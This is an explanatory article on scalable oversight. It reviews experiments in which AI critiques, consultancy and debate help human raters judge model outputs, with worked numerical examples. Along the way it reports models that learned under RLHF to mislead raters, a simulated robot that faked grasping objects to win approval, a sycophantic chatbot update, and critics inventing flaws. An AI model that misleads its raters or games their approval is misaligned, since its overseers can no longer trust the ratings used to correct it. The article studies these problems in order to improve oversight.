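# AI-written critiques and debate as aids to human raters facing persuasive outputs

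## How can a wrong answer win a rater's approval, and what help has been proposed?

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, usually a person, can supervise a stronger AI system. Companies already pay people to rate chatbots' answers and train the chatbots on those ratings, so the training depends on how well the raters spot mistakes. Raters miss some mistakes, particularly when they are short of time and the answer is long and fluent.

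Researchers have proposed two main ways of helping raters. In a critique, an AI assistant writes a comment that points to a claimed flaw in the output. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person reads both arguments and picks an answer. Whether either aid looks useful depends heavily on the baseline that the aided rater is compared with.

### From a rating to a training signal

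The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Next, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

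Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and what score the learned reward model gives it. Training raises the score directly. It raises approval only to the extent that the reward model imitates the raters well, and correctness only to the extent that the raters can recognise it.

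Suppose raters catch a certain kind of error three times in ten, so a smooth wrong answer wins approval 70% of the time, while a correct but awkwardly worded answer to the same question wins it 60% of the time. A reward model that imitates those raters faithfully will score the wrong answer higher, and training will make the wrong answer more common, even if nobody intends this. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people under time limits take shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive, agreeable or long.

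OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people watching the clips approved. The researchers then drew thick white lines into the scene to help raters judge depth.

A more recent case involved a product with millions of users and a much vaguer standard of success. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and one of the changes was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in small tests seemed to like the update, but within days of releasing it OpenAI began to withdraw it, because the model had become sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*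 (2025), was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

Developers can train a model without raters when a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or software tests. They reward the model for passing the check, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places most current innovation in this method, but treats RLHF as a core stage that developers cannot easily drop. Raters' mistakes matter most on tasks that no program can check.

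Wrong outputs also differ in origin. An honest mistake is one that neither training nor instructions shaped to deceive. An output misleads by selection when it looks right because training rewarded whatever raters approved. This requires no intent to deceive, and Wen and colleagues report finding it after ordinary RLHF. A deliberately misleading output is one that a person or model wrote to get the rater to accept it.

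### One false sentence under each form of help

Suppose the evaluated model, the AI system whose output the rater is checking, is asked to summarize this invented text: "The Tellow bridge closed in March after an inspector found cracks in two cables. The council chose repair over replacement. Cars returned in August, but lorries must wait until workers fit the second cable next spring." It writes: "The Tellow bridge closed in March after an inspection found cracked cables. The council decided to repair it. The bridge reopened to all traffic in August." The last sentence is false because the bridge did not reopen to lorries in August.

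An unaided rater has only the text and the summary. The summary gets the month right and the bridge did reopen, so a rater with many summaries to get through may well approve it despite its error. Three sentences are easy to check, but checking is difficult when the text is a novel or a codebase.

With a critique, the rater also reads a comment such as "The last sentence is wrong: in the text, only cars return in August." This is quick to check because the rater has to look at only one place in the text. But the assistant may add a second comment, that the text gives April as the month of the closure, which reports a flaw the output does not have. Papers call such an invented flaw a hallucinated bug, or a nitpick when the complaint is petty. A rater who trusts the second comment will reject a good sentence.

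Critiques of code work similarly. In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a function was supposed to open files only inside one folder. The code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name, and the critique pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. The model writing the critiques may also be a copy of the model being evaluated. In the experiments for OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), models criticised their own summaries as well as summaries by people, some of which were deliberately written to contain subtle but important errors. Raters who received help saw eight critiques per summary.

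The other forms of help ask the rater a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the summary accurate?", and have the rater judge arguments about the answer. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a comparison for debate, a single AI has to defend one answer, chosen by coin flip. If the coin gives "accurate", the consultant might argue that the text confirms the March closure, the repair and the return of traffic in August, so every sentence is correct. The judge may ask whether every kind of vehicle came back. The consultant, which must keep defending its answer, may reply that the text mentions no further closure after August, which is true but doesn't answer the question. If the coin gives "inaccurate", the consultant brings up the lorries.

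In open consultancy the AI chooses which answer to defend, so it defends the right one as often as the model gets the question right. A model that wrote "all traffic" may well defend it. The name comes from Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), an Alignment Forum essay whose version includes training that rewards the AI for convincing the judge. Most later experiments keep the name but leave out the training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares everyday use to the consultancy judge's position, since in both cases one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

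In a debate the judge hears both sides, and each side can answer the other. For example, one debater quotes the clause about lorries, and its opponent replies that a summary may leave out exceptions. The first debater answers that "all traffic" is a false claim, which is worse than an omission. The hope, since the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, is that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

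One of the comparisons in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is *double consultancy*, in which the judge sees a case for each answer but neither AI can see or rebut the other's. Comparing it with debate shows how much of any benefit comes from refutation.

Many debate experiments also hide the source from the judge but let the AIs read it. In the bridge example, the judge would see the summary, the arguments and whatever snippets the AIs chose to reveal, with a mark certifying that each quotation is genuine. A consultant arguing that the summary is accurate could then quote only the words "returned in August", and the quotation would still be marked as genuine.

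### Scoring the rater

Most debate and consultancy experiments use two-way choices with one correct answer, so guessing scores 50%, and a judge who scores 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often raters approve wrong outputs, which matters most for training. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate. When they compare a model before and after RLHF, they calculate it only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that raters face the same questions.

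An average can rise while approval of wrong outputs also rises. In the invented figures below, a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right.

| | Right answers approved (of 75) | Wrong answers approved (of 25) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 45 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater with an assistant | 69 | 20 | 74 |
| Rater who approves everything | 75 | 25 | 75 |

The assistant raises the rater's accuracy from 60% to 74%, which would look like a success in a paper's abstract, but the rater also goes from approving 40% of the wrong answers to approving 80% of them. The assistant has mostly taught the rater to approve answers, which is usually the correct judgment because the model is usually right.

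Whether the assistant helps also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. If the rater's habits stay the same but half the answers are wrong, the rater alone still scores 60%, approving 30 of 50 right answers and rejecting 30 of 50 wrong ones. With the assistant, the rater approves 46 right answers but rejects only 10 wrong ones, which lowers the score to 56%.

For this reason, the more careful experiments split accuracy by whether the output, or the assistant, was right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did so with language models as judges and no humans. In open consultancy, those judges scored well when the consultant had picked the right answer and badly when it had picked the wrong one. Only this split reveals over-reliance, which means following the assistant when it is wrong and so doing worse than one would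 have done unaided.

### What the helped rater has to beat

There are four baselines in common use, and a result against one says little about the others.

Consultancy with a coin flip is often the gentlest. The judge's accuracy is the average over the two assignments, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it. Write *a* for the share of cases in which the judge accepts a consultant who is defending the right answer, and *b* for the share in which the judge accepts one who is defending the wrong answer. Then:

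accuracy = ½ (*a* + 1 − *b*)

If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, the judge is correct 60% of the time. If the consultant becomes more persuasive on both sides, raising those rates to 98% and 90%, the judge's accuracy falls to 54%. A consultant who always convinces the judge brings it down to 50%. Debate does not have this weakness built in, because the judge must choose between the two sides.

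Michael and colleagues used a coin flip to decide which answer the consultant argues for, so that the judge starts with the same even odds as in a debate. The coin flip also imitates a worst case of RLHF in which the model is dishonest half the time, though they note that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

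The unaided baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of rater on the same items without help. How hard it is to beat depends on whether evidence is hidden from the rater. Judges who have never seen the story can do little more than guess. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial belief was between 45% and 55%. In the study by Khan and colleagues, unaided human judges reached 60% accuracy, and judges did better than that even with help from a consultant who was wrong half the time, so the unaided baseline is easier to beat in this setting than the consultant baseline.

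On tasks where the judge could see everything the AIs saw, Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but little or no better than when they answered the question directly. Comparing debate only with consultancy would have missed the second result.

Roger argues in *Open consultancy* that debate researchers should have to beat open consultancy, partly because ordinary RLHF closely resembles it. On this argument, an AI trained to be convincing will pick the true side whenever that side is easier to argue to the particular judge. One commenter replied that the true side is often not easier to argue to non-experts, who may find a plausible-looking proof that the square root of 3 is rational as satisfying as a proof that it is irrational. Another commenter, who had helped to choose the 50/50 design, accepted the idea but thought the fair comparison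 was with an equally "open" debate, and worried that judges might start deferring once the model becomes reasonably trustworthy.

That worry leads to the assistant alone, which is in practice the hardest of the four baselines to beat. A rater who always agrees with the model is exactly as accurate as the model, with no effort. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a judge who always accepted the open consultant's chosen answer would have been right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one and 71% of questions with images.

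Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 participants hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of questions correctly alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. They would have done about 4 points better by simply accepting the model's answers, a statistically significant difference.

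Even when people working with an AI assistant outscore the assistant alone, this doesn't prove that they judge its answers well. In an earlier experiment, people working with a chatbot outscored both unaided people and the chatbot. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions the participants who continued past one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. A rater can do that without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the rater can.

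## Do AI-written critiques help raters find errors they would miss?

AI-written critiques help people find more flaws, but it is much less clear that they improve people's ratings. OpenAI ran the two experiments that started this line of work, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Both teams also tried to measure whether raters reached the right verdict more often with model-written critiques, and neither could show a difference.

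### Summaries with eight critiques attached

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. The models learned by imitating human-written summaries and critiques. In a typical example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

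In the main experiment, raters read a question about a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary that answered it, then listed as many different flaws in the summary as they could find. Some worked alone. Others also saw the model's critiques, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them with a click and then edit it. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by an honest person, and one that was deliberately misleading. Two raters reviewed each summary, one with critiques and one without, so each question had six raters.

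Raters who saw AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. In an earlier trial of the same setup, raters found 0.74 flaws per summary alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in every case. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions from the summary, though raters also reported more factual errors and more serious flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so the extra flaws they reported were largely in the model's words.

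A rater who sees eight critiques might accept some bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the flaws that raters reported in them. The writers considered 73% of the flaws valid when raters worked alone and 71% when raters had the critiques. But the critiques led raters to report more flaws in total. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and if the same percentages hold for everything the raters wrote, invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

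What the raters could learn from this model was also limited, because its training critiques came from the same pool of people. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues describe the experiment as using models to make their raters more careful. People still wrote substantially more helpful critiques than the model did.

### Why nobody could show that the ratings improved

The raters with help also gave lower ratings. On summaries by the model, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for raters without help, and their average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.9 instead of 5.6. If the summaries were that flawed, the lower ratings are more accurate. But raters who have just read eight critiques of mixed quality might also mark down a good summary. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because there is no answer key to check the ratings against. Saunders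 and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good output may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

The team had first tried a more direct test, in which a rater chose the better of two answers and the verdict of five unaided people served as the correct one. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The team dropped the test because detecting any effect required too much labelling.

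Detecting a small gain from critiques takes a lot of rater time. If critiques raise a rater's chance of picking the better summary from 75% to 78%, researchers need about 3,100 verdicts from raters with critiques and another 3,100 from raters without them to detect the gain by the usual statistical standards. If both groups judge the same pairs and five other people read each pair to supply the reference verdict, the total is nearly 22,000 readings, or more than 2,000 hours at six minutes each.

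A second problem, which more readings wouldn't solve, is that the reference panel also works without help. If a flaw is so subtle that nearly everyone misses it, the panel will miss it too, and a rater who notices it thanks to a critique will be marked wrong. Critiques are supposed to help raters find exactly these flaws. The task was also fairly easy, as Saunders and colleagues point out, which left little room for improvement.

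Experimenters can avoid these problems by planting a flaw, so that they know what there is to find. The 2022 team did this with deliberately misleading summaries, and the 2024 team based its training method on planted flaws.

### How OpenAI trained a critic of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained from a model in the GPT-4 family. It critiqued mostly Python code that ChatGPT had written in answer to real requests. Each critique quotes several places in the code, with a comment on each.

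Training began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT answers and explaining each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. They could also run an existing critic on the altered code, and were told to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code, three from models and one assembled from the contractor's own explanation. They used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick and whether it contained an invented bug. They also gave each critique an overall score relative to the others. Their instructions were to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise.

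The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that learned to predict the overall score. The training therefore rewarded the critic for writing critiques that a contractor was likely to prefer, not directly for finding the planted bug. Planting the bug made the contractor's preference better informed, because the contractor already knew of one important bug that a good critique should mention.

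Collecting opinions about critiques of ordinary code would have been cheaper, but contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to. The team also trained critics without any code containing deliberately inserted bugs, and these did far worse at finding bugs, though GPT-4 graded that comparison in place of people.

### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

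A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off without retraining the critic, McAleese and colleagues added a search when the critic writes.

The software first forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the code and commenting on it, and does this four times to get four alternatives. The reward model scores them and the software keeps the best two. It removes the ending of each, forces the critic to quote another passage, and collects four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques of different lengths, four from the first round and eight from each of the other three. The software then picks the one with the highest value of

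reward model's score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

The length bonus, added to the reward model's score for each passage a critique quotes, controls how strongly selection favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, another quotes four and scores 0.7, and a third quotes six and scores 0.1. With a bonus of zero, the shortest wins. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, so the middle one wins. With a bonus of 0.4, the longest wins with 2.5. The reward model's score still counts, so a long critique full of weak complaints needs a large bonus to win. CriticGPT's standard setting produced four quoted passages on average.

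McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a chatbot. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training again at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

### Person, critic and team

The human comparison group was contractors who reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues claim only that these contractors are representative of the people who produce ChatGPT's training data, not that they are the best reviewers available. In the team condition, a contractor started from a critique that CriticGPT had already written and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them.

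The fairest test uses naturally occurring bugs, meaning mistakes that ChatGPT made and a rater had already caught. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written each one, while looking at a description of the known bug.

| On naturally occurring bugs | Coverage of severe problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks | How often contractors preferred it to a critique by a person alone |
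|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | n/a |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

The person in the team therefore finds little that the critic misses, but removes some of its false claims. The critic can also make fewer false claims by writing shorter critiques, but then it finds fewer bugs, and the team balanced the two better than the critic alone did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as quite high in absolute terms.

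OpenAI reported two preference rates of about 63% for CriticGPT's critiques. Contractors preferred them to human-written critiques 63% of the time, according to the paper's abstract, and to ordinary ChatGPT's critiques 63% of the time, according to OpenAI's announcement. Both are moderate preferences, since 50% would mean the critiques were equally good, and neither shows that anyone rated the code more accurately. On bugs that contractors had planted, which are closer to what CriticGPT trained on, contractors preferred its critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time.

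The natural bugs are a biased sample too. A person had already caught every one of them, so they are easier to find than the average bug, and a test built from them can't measure how well critics find bugs that nobody caught.

In a further experiment, McAleese and colleagues did look for missed errors. They ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time.

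This is the best evidence in either paper that critiques reveal errors in real training data that raters had passed. It is weaker than a fourfold difference suggests, because the 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, and the 6% comes from a separate replication without critiques. The reviewers who saw a critique may also have accepted some invented flaws. In the other 76% of cases, they did not agree that the critique had found anything so serious, so the critic produced at least three unpersuasive or unimportant complaints for every one that mattered.

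### From flaws found to ratings corrected

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment on hard programming problems for which a test suite could determine whether a solution was correct. They paired a solution that passed with one that failed and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Contractors did this either with or without critiques of both solutions.

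The critiques did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so the team drew many samples to get solutions that contractors would find hard to tell apart. But each solution received only one critique, from an early version of the critic without the search procedure. That explanation is reasonable, but this was the only test in the study that scored people's verdicts against a known answer.

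Critiques can find more flaws without producing better ratings, and one reason is that critics also invent flaws. Suppose a rater sees 100 outputs, 40 of which have a flaw. Alone, the rater spots half of the flaws and never rejects a good output, and so gets 80 verdicts right. Now suppose the rater has help from a critic that names the real flaw in 75% of the flawed outputs but also invents a flaw in 50% of the good ones. The rater believes 80% of the real flaws it names and 20% of the invented ones.

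Without the critic, the rater would miss the flaws in 20 outputs. The critic names the flaw in 15 of them, and the rater believes it in 12. The critic also invents a flaw in 30 of the 60 good outputs, and the rater wrongly rejects 6. Overall, the number of correct verdicts rises from 80 to 86.

If the critic and the rater stay the same but only 10 of the 100 outputs are flawed, the rater alone misses 5 and judges 95 correctly. The critic helps the rater catch 3 of those 5, but its invented flaws lead the rater to wrongly reject 9 good outputs, so the score drops to 89.

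| Flawed outputs (of 100) | Invented flaws the rater believes | Correct verdicts alone | Flawed outputs newly caught | Good outputs newly rejected | Correct verdicts with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 80 | 12 | 6 | 86 |
| 10 | 20% | 95 | 3 | 9 | 89 |
| 40 | 50% | 80 | 12 | 15 | 77 |

In general, the change in accuracy is

*f* × *m* × *s* − (1 − *f*) × *w*

where *f* is the share of outputs with a flaw and *m* is the share of those that the rater would miss alone. The chance that the critic names the real flaw and the rater believes it is *s*, and the chance that the critic invents a flaw in a good output and the rater believes it is *w*. In the first two rows *m* is 0.5, *s* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.1, so the critiques help only if more than a quarter of the outputs are flawed. As the evaluated model improves, *f* falls, and a critic that used to help starts to do harm unless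 its invented flaws become rarer too. Against that, *m* may rise, since a better model's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to see.

The 2022 and 2024 experiments mostly measured how often critiques contain real and invented flaws, and provide much less evidence on how often raters believe each kind. Some invented flaws are hard to judge without expert knowledge. McAleese and colleagues print two comments by CriticGPT on a short encryption program and warn that at least one is invented. One complaint is that the program ignores a tag that protects the message against tampering, and the other is about the name under which the program loads its encryption library. Both are confident and technical, and a rater who doesn't know the library has no obvious reason to doubt either.

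A developer who worries most about rewarding hidden errors might still accept nine wrongly rejected answers to catch three flawed ones. But critics repeat the same kinds of mistakes, and McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent biases in the ratings could make the trained model worse. For example, if a critic always flags programs for lacking some unnecessary check, raters who trust the critic will teach the chatbot to add that check everywhere.

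### What newer tests add

Naming a flaw also doesn't guarantee the right verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave reviewers plausible but wrong patches (small changes to a program). All the reviewers were models in Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, so this is evidence about model judges. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those cases its own review had named the defect but apparently didn't treat it as a reason to reject. In the study's false alarms, reviewers mostly objected to behaviour that the official fix shares or demanded more than the task had asked for, which makes it hard to tell an invented flaw from a high standard. People reading a critique could make either mistake, because they too have to decide how much a flaw matters.

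Few published tests have people rate with critiques. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small one, in which four people scored a machine-learning paper with the help of an AI's critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the scores were much closer together. The critique may have shown all four people the same real weaknesses, or they may have anchored on it, a concern raised in the study. A test with four people and one paper is too small to tell which. Anchoring would matter for training because developers often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality, and a shared critique could make raters agree even when they are wrong.

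Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is a much larger study, with an unaided baseline and nine kinds of help for human raters. Its results are mostly relevant to how much people trust an assistant.

There is also evidence that AI critics now look where people don't. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were struck that the AI reviewers had opened a paper's published code and found problems there. One wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". This benefit differs from the one OpenAI measured in 2022, when raters and the model read the same short text. Here the critic does work that the rater would skip, which makes the critique more valuable but also harder to check. At least one of the scientists checked a criticism with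 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that scientist's verdict rested partly on a second AI.

### Do laboratories use critics?

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into the process its trainers use to rate answers. It also acknowledged that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an invented flaw. OpenAI's later accounts don't make clear what came of this plan. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for deployment in practice.

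OpenAI did deploy an automatic code reviewer, which can search the whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short answer. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it reviews every change that OpenAI's engineers propose to the company's own code, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Whoever proposed a change reads the comments and decides what to do about them.

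The team deliberately gave up some real bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug now saves 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At a 30% chance, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. This is essentially the earlier example of the 100 outputs with the rater's time added.

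To train models that write code, the same team prefers the opposite balance, with automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. So by OpenAI's description, the critic that gives feedback during this training is an automated check that does not need a human rater, and the critic that helps people is a separate tool for reviewing finished work.

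Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of comments from the review tool for people. They also report that fewer changes now need a bug fix afterwards, but give no figures for this. Engineers can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, so the 52.7% figure measures persuasion as much as accuracy. In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which shares its title with the post, Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether a comment on somebody else's code was right. She describes dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. She also says that some colleagues have begun to rely on the review as proof that code is safe.

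Outside OpenAI, programmers have acted on AI comments much less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that valid comments from automatic reviewers on GitHub led to a change 0.9% to 19.2% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 60% for valid comments by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. These tools and users differ too much from OpenAI's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a plausible comment often isn't enough to get someone to act.

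AI help can also slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial that Meta ran in late 2024 of a tool that drafts a fix for each comment a human reviewer makes. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's fixes as well as the author's code. Meta withdrew the tool, and the slowdown disappeared once Meta showed the fixes to authors and hid them from reviewers by default. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, however, eight critiques barely changed the time raters took, probably because a complaint about a one-paragraph summary takes only seconds to check.

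*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is too strong if such protocols include critiques. OpenAI's reviewer critiques code, including AI-written code, and a person decides what to do with the critiques. Trębacz presents this system as scalable oversight in practice. The claim holds up much better for debate and for the intended use of the 2022 and 2024 experiments, in which people would rate a chatbot's answers with a critic's help and the ratings would train the next model. OpenAI announced the beginning of that work, but neither the 2025 post nor the talk reports that it reached production. Some raters do consult an AI assistant, which is a looser practice. The guidelines for human annotators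 behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, cover the use of language models and web search, but the project's description of those guidelines doesn't mention a trained critic.

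## What happens to raters when the assistant is wrong?

In most experiments, raters can't reliably tell good advice from bad, so an assistant's mistakes can mislead them. The help that raises their accuracy most when the assistant is right can also lower it most when the assistant is wrong. Critics can mislead raters by inventing flaws, but an assistant can also reach the wrong verdict on a whole output and give fluent reasons for it.

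### Ten ways to show a rater the same fact-check

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, from October 2025, compares nine kinds of help on the same items, drawn from 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, wrote for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority vote served as the answer key. The raters came from Prolific, a recruitment website for paid studies. They had no special skill in fact-checking but could research each sentence online.

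The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they related to each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so 20 matching verdicts out of 33 gave about 61%.

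On all 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdict was right 87.7% of the time, and a single unaided rater was right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters beat it by about 11 points. The team therefore accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the majority vote on the other 280, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They picked the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so this figure is probably a little too high.

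The team then tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different portions of the assistant's output, from search results alone to everything, including the confidence score. The tenth group saw a one-turn debate, which consisted of one complete fact-check in favor of the sentence's accuracy and another against it. All the assisted groups read warnings that the assistant could be wrong.

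The only help that improved raters' accuracy by a statistically significant margin was showing them the search results and the quotations the assistant had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. (One chart caption gives the unaided baseline as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3% in three places, and the accuracies on the two halves of the data, discussed below, average 67.4%.) Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, and neither differed significantly from the baseline.

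The evidence for a gain from quotations is fairly weak. The p-value of 0.023 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the team compared nine kinds of help with one baseline, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.006. Quotations also did not significantly outperform most of the other kinds of help.

The effect of the AI's help on the 280 sentences depended on whether its own verdict was right. When it was right, raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts scored 86%, against 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right, scoring 79.3%, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, scoring 64.0% against 61.5%.

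The debate made no significant difference in either case, and the team thinks raters may have ignored it. This was a weak test of debate because raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition, and the model had no training in arguing for both sides.

The split also makes the quotations look somewhat better than they are. The team counted the assistant as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, but an assistant can find good sources and still reach a wrong verdict. Raters who see only those sources may then see nothing misleading.

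### How an assistant's reliability changes the average

A rater's overall accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. If *p* is the share of items on which it is right, then:

accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the assistant is wrong)

For the raters who saw quotations, this is 0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0%, or 73.3%, which matches the reported figure.

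The formula also gives a number that the DeepMind team shows only in a chart. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts, but not the confidence score, were right 69.8% of the time overall and 86% of the time when the AI was right. They must therefore have been right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing at random.

The table below keeps these accuracies fixed and varies only the assistant's reliability. The middle results column shows what the experiment found, and the columns on either side are calculations.

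| What the rater sees | Accuracy when the assistant is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall if *p* = 40% | Overall if *p* = 60.5% | Overall if *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 65.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 61.4% | 69.8% | 81.9% |
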